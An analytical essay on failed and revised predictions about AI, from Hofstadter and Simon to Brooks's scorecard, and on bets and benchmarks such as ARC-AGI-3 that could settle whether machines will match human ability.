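In 1979, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no pure chess program would ever beat everyone. Davis recalls that this seemed far-fetched to him even then. After Deep Blue, Hofstadter lowered his opinion of chess and also argued that good play wasn't what he wanted from AI. "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" he says in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He had wanted AI to reveal how people think all along, and in his view the program showed nothing about how people play chess or how Kasparov understands a board.

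This was a new standard for judging the machine, but Hofstadter had spent his career modelling how people think. He continued to judge language programs severely. In 2018 he published an essay on the shallowness of Google Translate, and in 2022 he showed that GPT-3 gave confident answers to nonsensical questions.

In a podcast posted in June 2023, Douglas Hofstadter said that it was traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He now thought that machines would soon eclipse people. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* (2023) collects the main passages and notes that many people had relied on his authority while he was dismissing AI systems.

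He explained in the interview that he had always thought machines could rival human intelligence in principle, but had assumed this was so far off that he needn't worry. He held the convergence view throughout and changed his mind only about when it would happen.

For years, Douglas Hofstadter was less confident in his skepticism about AI than his public writing suggested. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, once his student, describes a meeting at Google in May 2014 at which he told a room of AI researchers that their progress terrified him. His change of mind had therefore begun by 2014, although someone who read only his essays would date it to 2023 and attribute it to ChatGPT. He made some of his harshest public criticisms of AI between those years.

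### Caplan's exam

After ChatGPT scored a D on his autumn 2022 labour economics midterm, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, offered to bet on how long AI would take to do well. *AI Bet!* gives the terms he agreed in January 2023 with Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field. By 30 January 2029, Caplan would give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice and grade them as he grades his students. If it got an A on at least five, Barnett would win $500, and otherwise Caplan would.

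Caplan wrote that his reason was that at least 95 per cent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. His argument did not depend on how language models work. One reader objected in the comments that anyone who reasons like this will be right 95 per cent of the time but miss every important technology until it is too obvious to ignore.

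GPT-4 came out two months later and scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam. That was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class, though GPT-4 still got a basic question about supply and demand wrong. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett had marked another attempt himself, trying to be as fussy as Caplan, and gave it the same grade.

In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan recorded what he had expected, which few people do. He would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years, or an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He refused to concede the bet because he still thought he had a 10 to 15 per cent chance of winning by luck.

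He accepted the bet at about even stakes, so he presumably thought he had at least a 50 per cent chance of winning. One exam result lowered his estimate to between 10 and 15 per cent, which means his odds shrank by a factor of roughly six to nine, or more if he had started out more confident.

Caplan suspected that GPT-4 had seen the questions and model answers in training, because his blog post about the first attempt contained them. Friends who knew the field told him that it hadn't. He then tried GPT-4 on a different midterm, for another course, and it did better than every student. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who would not believe in the resurrection until he had touched the wounds, and declared that this was the real deal.

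Caplan changed his mind about whether AI could do well on exams, but only somewhat about everything else. He made another bet, with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, that AI would not transform the world economy by 2044. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. This is consistent with his change of mind about exams, since a program can write an excellent exam answer without changing output per worker much.

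### Simon, Minsky and Hinton

The best-known failed predictions of "soon" come from people who built the machines. In 1957 Herbert Simon made four forecasts for the next ten years. Besides his chess forecast, he said that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. He expected such abilities to grow quickly because he and Allen Newell had just written a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics.

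In the same talk, Simon said the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive" with the range the human mind handles. Open Philanthropy (2016) takes this as a sign that he expected very general AI within a few decades. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

By 1967 a computer could beat Dreyfus at chess but could not beat a master. Dreyfus wrote at length about the failed forecast, and accused Simon of playing down the difficulties and implying that the prediction had nearly come true. Papert's reply had a chapter on these charges titled "Liars?". The chess forecast came true thirty years late. Simon was willing to call Deep Blue's play thinking, which suggests that he still counted the result in his favour. The deadline for the 1965 forecast passed in 1985. Writers on AI often quote that forecast but rarely mention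 anything Simon said about it afterwards.

Some forecasts from this period included a margin of error. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. He was also wrong, even allowing for that margin.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation people would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence. His bolder forecast, the one people remember, came in November 1970, when *Life* magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. The reporter, Brad Darrach, put this to others in the field, and many found it a little wishful and estimated fifteen years instead.

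Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970, *Life* quoted him as saying that a machine would match the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Both predictions were wrong. Minsky later said that *Life* had misquoted him, which nobody can now check, but he did not dispute the 1967 prediction, which is in one of his own books. By 1982 he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on, so he had clearly changed his mind about its difficulty, whatever he had told *Life*.

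Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, said at a conference in Toronto in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Neural networks had recently become very good at classifying photographs, and they could learn from far more scans than a doctor sees in a lifetime.

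Hospitals are still hiring radiologists. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 of them, 55 per cent more than in 2016. Programs now read some scans very well. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to screen for breast cancer found 29 per cent more cancers than those working in the usual way, and did 44 per cent less reading. But a radiologist also talks to patients and other doctors, performs procedures, and takes the blame for mistakes.

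Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. It is reasonable to say he meant only image analysis, since his argument was about images. But his advice to stop training radiologists only makes sense if reading images is nearly the whole job, and that assumption turned out to be wrong.

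### A sceptic who kept score

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, and a few say "not in my lifetime", by which he means not before 2050. Brooks holds that people are machines, so he doesn't say "never", but he doubts that progress will be fast. Brooks (2026) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that new ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and changes in the economy each move at their own pace, and that people go wrong by assuming they all move together.

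Many readers in 2018 thought him gloomy. He now thinks that he was a little too optimistic overall, and his record supports him:

| Prediction in 2018 | Position in 2026, by his account |
|---|---|
| Electric cars reach 30% of US sales no earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028 | Waymo in five cities in 2025, aiming for ten in 2026 |
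| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks no earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one such task |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house, in a laboratory, no earlier than 2025 | No plausible demonstration |
| A new "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, based on work already published | Language models, in 2023 |

He also kept a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and he judged that none had come true, even late.

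In mid-2026 Brooks settled seven more predictions ahead of their dates. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* lists 19 as still open, five of them marked "not in my lifetime". He settled the two robot predictions for 2028 early because eight of the ten years had passed without visible progress. That is a decent reason to doubt that progress will come in the next eighteen months, though the same reasoning would have misled someone sceptical about machines' language ability in 2020.

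One weakness of his scoring is that a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if something happens before the date he gave, so every year in which nothing happens counts in his favour, even if he expected more. He admits this about his forecasts for people on Mars, which he now thinks were wildly optimistic but still expects to score as "not wrong".

The other weakness is that Brooks grades his own predictions, which matters most for taxis. He had predicted that a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, even in a restricted area, would come no earlier than 2032. Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like that by the end of 2024, eight years early. Brooks introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", instead of marking himself wrong. It covers achievements that look like what he had doubted but differ from what companies had promised. He put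 Waymo's service there because its cars call on remote staff when they are stuck, and because the company pays gig workers to do things like closing a door that a passenger left open.

There is good evidence that remote staff help Waymo's cars. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. Waymo later said that its cars sometimes send a request for a human check at such junctions, and that these requests had piled up. So many cars were waiting that they blocked streets. When people said "driverless" in 2018, they meant that no person would be involved.

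Still, passengers ride in cars with no driver, which would have surprised someone who had heard only the prediction. Brooks has now agreed to count services with remote helpers when judging his forecast about fifty cities, because he expects to be right either way. He has not done the same for his 2032 forecast, which would then be wrong. That forecast should probably count as a miss or half a miss, but the rest of his record would still be much better than the executives'.

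His assessment of his prediction about conversation is open to a similar doubt. In 2018 he expected an agent that keeps track of long-term context to be in use by 2025. He now says he was too optimistic, because language models lack real episodic memory. But several chatbots have stored notes about their users between conversations since 2024, so a more lenient judge might have counted the prediction as correct.

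### Four kinds of response

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Concession | Caplan on exams; Hofstadter in 2023; Hinton on the date |
| A narrower claim | Dreyfus on amateur chess; Hinton on images; Brooks on taxis |
| A new test | Hofstadter after Deep Blue; Caplan's second midterm |
| Silence | Simon on his 1965 forecast, as far as the usual histories record |

Minsky's response to *Life* doesn't fit anywhere in the table, because he denied making the prediction. Bar-Hillel doesn't belong in it either, because he died before the outcome of his prediction was known.

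When someone later narrows a prediction, the original text usually shows whether the change is a correction or an excuse. Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess was indeed in the present tense. Hinton's advice was about a profession, so saying he meant images defends his argument but not what he told hospitals to do. Brooks can point to what companies were promising in 2018, but he wrote the rule about hidden human help only after his prediction depended on it.

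New tests vary in the same way. Caplan ordered a second exam because the first could have misled him in a specific way, and he accepted the result. Hofstadter was sincere in asking that a chess program explain human thought, but no chess result could have met that request, so no game could have changed his view of machines. A reader can judge a new test by asking whether the person who proposed it would have conceded more if the machine had passed it too.

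These concessions are weaker evidence than they seem, because people conceded different things. Caplan gave up a forecast about exams but kept his doubts about AI's effect on the economy. Hinton abandoned his five-year timeline but still expected change in the same direction. Hofstadter stopped believing that human-level AI was far off. None of them had claimed that machines would never match humans across the full range of abilities, so none had that belief to give up, and Simon and Minsky never stopped expecting success. The cases are evidence of how people respond when a predicted date or a claim about one task turns out to be wrong.

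### Which cases people remember

These cases are a poor sample because they are famous. Simon's ten years and Minsky's three to eight appear in histories of AI because they were bold and wrong. Nobody remembers a colleague who once said in private that it might take a century. Correct doubts are forgotten too. Many people must have expected no human-level machine by 1985, but when the year ended without one, nothing prompted anyone to look up their predictions. Brooks's doubts are easy to find only because he has spent eight years publishing them.

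Changes of mind are also reported selectively. A famous sceptic's public conversion is news, and Hofstadter's reached a column in *The New York Times* within weeks. His private fears of 2014 went unnoticed until Mitchell put them in a book five years later. Most people who revise a view about machines just stop stating the old one. Bets are an exception, because it is awkward for the loser to say nothing. Since 2020 Metaculus has run a question called *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?*

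Published responses to failed predictions show that some people revise their views, but give almost no indication of how many do. Suppose that 1,000 people publish predictions about machines that turn out wrong. Twenty of them write about it afterwards, and 12 of the 20 admit the mistake. That is 60 per cent of those who responded, but the share of all 1,000 who changed their minds could be anywhere from 1.2 per cent, if the 980 silent ones all kept their old views, to 99.2 per cent, if they all changed them.

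In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala tried to get round part of this problem by studying 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, including many that are now forgotten. More than a third of the predictions, whenever they were made, put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts' dates were much like everyone else's. In a 2014 paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, they concluded that experts are generally overconfident about AI and that all forecasters should be less certain.

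Even that collection holds only predictions that somebody wrote down, and it favours people who were willing to name a date over those who thought "never". It also doesn't record what people believed ten years after their predictions. To find out how often people revise their views, a researcher would have to list the names before the outcomes were known and later go back to all of them, including those reluctant to discuss it.

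## Tests and bets that would count against each view

People who make vague predictions can decide afterwards what they meant. Agreeing on a test with an opponent makes this harder, as long as the two sides expect different results and settle beforehand who will judge and by what date.

Suppose a sceptic gives machines a 10 per cent chance of passing some test by 2030 if "never" is true, and a believer in convergence gives them an 80 per cent chance if convergence is true. An onlooker who accepts both figures and is undecided between the two views should lower her belief in "never" from 50 per cent to 11 if a machine passes, and raise it to 82 if none does. Without a date, a failure would only show that machines had not passed yet. If the judge announces the wrong result one time in five, a reported pass should lower her belief in "never" only to 28 per cent, rather than 11.

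### A two-hour conversation

The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each exchange typed messages for two hours with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. Each judge then decides which candidates are human and ranks all four from least to most human. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank has to be at least as high as that of two of the three people. A three-member committee picks the judges. It has one member from each side and one who holds a middle position.

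These conditions are much stricter than those of the five-minute chats in which GPT-4.5 passed for human. Cameron Jones, who ran that experiment, says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that with the right prompts, language models can show the same tone, humour and fallibility as people. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, objected in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that someone who can fool many ordinary people can't necessarily fool a trained judge. Kurzweil and Kapor had asked for two-hour interviews more than twenty years earlier, which weakens the suspicion that Marcus invented a harder test because a machine had passed the easy one.

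Under the ranking rule, even a perfect imitation could easily fail a single trial. If no judge could tell the computer from the people, and they all ranked the candidates by guesswork, the computer would finish in the top two about half the time, or slightly more often because ties count in its favour. The rules require at least three trials in each session but don't say how many the computer has to pass. The committee should decide this before 2029.

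Nobody seems to have held a formal session of the Turing test for Kurzweil's bet yet. As of September 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave him an 85 per cent chance of winning.

If Kapor wins, Kurzweil's date was wrong, but a machine could still pass the Turing test in 2035. If Kurzweil wins, the result should count strongly against Landgrebe and Smith, who argued that no computer could ever pass. It would not count against Gelernter, who never doubted that computers could imitate people. Rapaport (2026) thinks that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a program to be intelligent. On his view, a pass could change how people treat machines even if it left the argument about their inner workings unchanged.

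### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet with Marcus in December 2024. According to Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by then:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal text
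- write obituaries as good as those in *The New York Times*, without inventing anything
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve puzzles in it
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize
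- turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. At those stakes, the bet is good for Brundage only if he is at least 91 per cent sure of winning, while Marcus needs only to think he has a 9 per cent chance. Both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both have promised to donate the money whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

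The last four tasks would challenge the most able people alive. Even if AI does the other six, Brundage needs it to do two of these, so he could lose the bet even if a machine follows films, drafts briefs and writes software as well as people do. Both men agreed beforehand that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, so a win for Brundage should change people's minds a good deal. A win for Marcus would be weaker evidence because AI could have managed anywhere from none to seven of the tasks. Readers should therefore consider how many tasks AI completed rather than who won.

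In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning. Forecasters on the same site gave a 96 per cent chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. They expected AI to achieve some of the items on the list, but not enough of them in time. These estimates are old for this field, and the bet is still open.

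A panel that both men accept will judge the bet, with wide discretion. The judges may count a task as done if someone could do it with about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has done it. They will have to judge the books and screenplays by taste, and in experiments by Millet and colleagues, people liked art less when a label named an AI as the artist. The published terms don't require hiding the author's identity from the judges, but doing so would make the contest fairer.

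Marcus and Brundage left out the physical tasks from Marcus's earlier lists, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the bet to depend on advances in hardware and Brundage follows robotics less closely. Even success on all ten tasks wouldn't show that AI matches the full range of human abilities. Marcus also isn't arguing that machines will never match people, since his criticism is mainly of language models.

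### Running out of hard tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, created the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, which people can solve without special knowledge. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 did very well on the first of them. Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that o3 was not AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks. He proposed that human-level AI will have arrived when no one can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

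He also predicted that o3 might score under 30 per cent on the next test, ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person could score over 95 per cent without training. A high score by o3 would have counted against his view. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored under 5 per cent.

An advantage of this criterion is that engineers can't train a program for a test nobody has written yet. Its weakness is that it doesn't say who decides whether it has been met, or by when. If nobody has found an easy task that machines fail, perhaps there isn't one, or perhaps nobody has looked hard enough. The result also depends on which tasks are allowed. If folding a stranger's laundry counts, anyone can already meet Chollet's challenge to find a task that is easy for people but hard for machines.

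A sharper version would be to give a team of test-writers a year and a budget to find something that most adults do easily and the best machines can't. The two sides could also agree to measure how long each new test lasts before machines pass it. The first ARC-AGI test, released in 2019, lasted about five years.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Players get no instructions for its simple turn-based games and have to discover the rules, the goal and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's revised paper of April 2026 gives the best score at release as 0.50 per cent.

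The scoring is severe. For each level a machine completes, it gets

(human actions / machine actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 moves and the machine needs 20, the machine scores 25 per cent for that level, and if it needs 50 it scores 4 per cent. Low scores at release therefore came partly from wasted moves, which the designers wanted to punish because a program can stumble through a game by trying everything.

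In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8 per cent, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 and, in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7. Anyone extrapolating from the spring scores would have expected no progress for years.

Those figures come from ARC Prize's standard setup, which gives every company's model the same plain interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives results for a setup that uses OpenAI's own context-management tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with these tools. News reports compared that figure with Sol's 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a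 harness, not the model* rightly calls this a comparison between two different tests, though TNW's own first report had made it too.

The score from the standard setup is better for comparing companies and for following progress since March. For comparing Astra with people, there is a good case for using the score with OpenAI's memory tools, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the standard setup made its models look worse than they were. ARC Prize had a good reason for keeping custom software off its main leaderboard at release. Researchers found that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with software built by hand for it, and 0 on an unfamiliar one. But OpenAI's memory tools aren't specific to any game, so this objection applies less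 to them.

ARC Prize had predicted that machines would still need more moves than people even after they learned to finish the games. With OpenAI's tools, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize admitted that its prediction had failed. The median covers only people who finished the level, but it is still an easier standard than the second-best of ten players, which The Decoder described as the standard at release.

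In April, when the best models still scored below 1 per cent, Chollet said that a rapid rise would be real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported. After Astra, he said that progress had been twice as fast as he had expected, and he brought forward his date for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). He and his colleagues still don't call Astra AGI, because the games are small, closed worlds with fixed rules.

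### FrontierMath

Scores in mathematics rose almost as much. When FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6 per cent, a figure ASCII.jp also reports in *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*.

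The two scores come from slightly different versions of the exam. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems instead of 50, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Corrections can raise a score, because a model gets no credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong, but they can explain only a little of this rise. If 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and none of them could earn credit, a score of 5 per cent overall would mean about 9 per cent on the sound problems.

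These results count against anyone who predicted that machines would not soon learn unfamiliar games or solve research-level problems. How much they count against the view that machines will never match human ability depends on what the person holding it expected. If she thought in 2025 that such scores were about as likely whether or not machines would ever match people, she has learned something about how fast machines are improving, but nothing about whether they will eventually match people. If she had called such scores impossible, she has lost a good reason for her view.

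### Matching the forecasters

Forecasting looks like an ideal subject for a test because events show who was right. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

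In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 on its benchmark, where lower is better, and that the best language model it had tested scored 0.101. If the models' past linear trend continued, they would match the superforecasters in about November 2026, though the institute's range ran from December 2025 to January 2028.

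Even if a model's average falls to 0.081, someone can still ask whether the questions were typical of what forecasters do, or whether the model copied its answers from a betting market. The result could also be luck. If the difference between a model's score and a superforecaster's has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, the average difference over 100 questions has a standard error of 0.02, which is as large as the gap in 2025. Using 400 questions would halve the error.

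The harder dispute is about the rest of the job, such as choosing questions worth asking and explaining an answer to a client. Superforecasters understand this work best, so they are natural judges of whether a program does it as well as they do, but they also earn money and respect from it. The same people sit on the LEAP panel, whose majority opinion decides whether AGI exists when the institute resolves its own question. A superforecaster might vote no because she sees something missing that outsiders overlook, or because she doesn't want to be replaceable, and nobody could tell which from her vote.

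A reasonable way to avoid this problem is for the two sides to agree first on how small a gap in accuracy counts as a match. People and machines can then forecast the same questions at the same time, and the two sides can check the forecasts against what happens. Clients who don't know which reports came from a machine can judge everything else about them. The same method could work for doctors, lawyers and teachers, who are also both the people machines would have to match and the obvious experts on whether machines have done so.

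### Evasion or learning

Some people think machines have already passed the tests. Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argued this in a 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They say we should judge machines by the standards we use for people. Nobody expects a person to be perfect or expert in everything before granting that she has general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems now have general intelligence too.

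*Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* criticises sceptics who keep changing the test. It says their hypotheses "retreat before each new success, always predicting failure just beyond current achievements", and it treats this as dogma rather than science.

Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that good performance on particular tasks isn't enough to show general intelligence. He also returned the accusation, arguing that Chen and colleagues had reached their answer by redefining AGI. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traced their claim to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) concludes that the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another.

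That last verdict seems right. A person who can't drive, cook or speak French still has general intelligence, so Chen and colleagues can fairly say the same of a program with gaps in its abilities. But the gaps matter when asking whether machines match the full range of human abilities, because some people can do what the program can't. Someone could therefore accept everything in the comment and still believe that machines will never match that full range.

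One answer to the complaint about retreating hypotheses is that people can have two honest reasons for changing a test. Sometimes a machine passes in a way that shows the test was a poor stand-in for the harder-to-measure ability it was meant to represent, as Deep Blue did with chess. People also write new tests because the old ones can no longer distinguish one model from another. But if someone predicts that machines will fail each of five successive tests and they pass them all, those still count as five wrong predictions, however good each new test is.

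When someone replaces an old test with a new one, it helps to ask whether they ever called the old test sufficient, and whether they named the new one before a machine passed the old one. Searle does well on both counts, because he said in 1980, decades before programs could hold a conversation, that perfect conversation would not show understanding. Landgrebe and Smith do worse, because they said a machine could not pass without saying how long the conversation would be.

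ARC Prize has a mixed record of setting its standards in advance. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The sceptical essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* had likewise called ARC-AGI-2 a low bar rather than a test of AGI, before models had cleared it. Neither can fairly be accused of changing its standard afterwards. But ARC Prize is only now exploring what should come next, such as tests of open-ended innovation, and it will design them knowing what Astra can do. Test-writers keep the tasks that current machines fail, so a new test will start with low scores whichever view is true, and how long the scores stay low is better evidence.

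Enthusiasts should have to answer the same questions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that when the company launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said people might one day look back and date AGI to "about this model". OpenAI gave prominence at the launch to Astra's score of 99.9 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. It reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks, according to EconoTimes (2026). The company hasn't formally claimed that Astra is AGI. If it did so because of the ARC-AGI-3 score, it would be replacing the test in its charter with one that a machine has already passed.

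### What should trouble the convergence view

Believers in convergence rarely say what would make them less confident, but a long stall should. If companies trained models with a hundred times more computing power over ten years, tried several different designs, and saw no improvement on unfamiliar problems, it would be reasonable to suspect a barrier.

The record of 2026 so far is close to the opposite of a stall. A little evidence points the other way. Pixel Magazine noted that when Astra launched, the independent testers Artificial Analysis gave it the same overall score as its predecessor, while it scored clearly higher on Epoch AI's index of more than 50 benchmarks. How big an advance looks depends on the choice of tests, but a model that ties with its predecessor on one index and improves eightfold on another isn't evidence of a stall.

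A stall in AI progress would count against the view that machines can match human ability only if people were still trying to advance AI. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, and that AI executives have jointly called for a slowdown. If governments or companies hold AI back on purpose, a decade without progress would be weak evidence about what machines can do.

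Lasting failure at physical work would be a more specific test. Brooks says nobody has yet shown a robot that can reliably do the household jobs on his 2018 list. The best recent news comes from factories. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate.

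A working production line is a harder setting than a laboratory, so this result is some evidence. But it covers only one task, in a place that people have arranged to suit machines, and at that rate a robot missorts 40 of every 1,000 parts. Marcus's unfamiliar kitchen would be a better test. If no robot can cook in one by 2035, someone who expects convergence by 2040 should be worried, but someone who expects it in 2150 needn't be.

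Long tasks without supervision are difficult because errors accumulate. If a machine gets each step right 96 per cent of the time and never corrects its mistakes, it will complete a 20-step task 44 per cent of the time and a 50-step task only 13 per cent of the time. Human workers make mistakes too, but they catch many of them.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives the company's own figures for Astra. It completed 72.6 per cent of the tasks on a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes each, while its predecessor completed 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes. It scored 59.3 per cent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on automating workflows with several steps. These scores leave large gaps for a model that solved nearly all the puzzle games, and none of the tasks lasts anywhere near as long as the months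 for which people are responsible for their work in a job. But the scores are rising, and they would count against the view that machines will match human ability only if they stopped rising well short of what people manage.

It would also be troubling if scores kept rising and machines still couldn't do the jobs, as has happened so far in radiology. Critics in Live Science argue that Astra's record scores owe a lot to heavy tuning of prompts. If so, the scores overstate what an ordinary customer will get. But slow adoption has many other causes, including law, cost, habit and the need for someone to take the blame, all of which would remain even if machines could fully do the work. To separate ability from adoption, researchers could pick real jobs at random, give each to a machine and to a person for several months, and let the clients compare the results without knowing which was which.

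### How much each result should count

The table applies this to an onlooker who starts at 50 per cent for "never". The probabilities are illustrative guesses, and readers can substitute their own. Each row considers one result on its own, because several of the results would have a common cause. Someone whose reason for believing "never" allows for all of these results would stay at 50 per cent in every row.

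| Result | Probability if "never" is true | Probability if convergence is true | View it hurts | New belief in "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another screen-based benchmark goes from near zero to near 100% | 90% | 95% | "Never", barely | 49% |
| A computer passes the Kurzweil–Kapor test by the end of 2029 | 30% | 60% | "Never" | 33% |
| The same pass, for someone who thinks Landgrebe and Smith are right if "never" is true | 2% | 60% | "Never", severely | 3% |
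| No computer passes it by then | 70% | 40% | Convergence, mostly its early dates | 64% |
| AI does at least eight of the Marcus–Brundage tasks by the end of 2027 | 5% | 15% | "Never" | 25% |
| AI does fewer than eight | 95% | 85% | Convergence, barely | 53% |
| A robot cooks in unfamiliar kitchens as well as most adults by 2035 | 30% | 60% | "Never" | 33% |
| No robot does so by then | 70% | 40% | Convergence, mostly its early dates | 64% |
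| Ten years without progress on unfamiliar problems, despite a hundred times more computing power and no deliberate slowdown | 40% | 10% | Convergence | 80% |
| By 2050, funded teams can no longer find any task, physical ones included, that is easy for people and hard for machines | 2% | 40% | "Never", severely | 5% |
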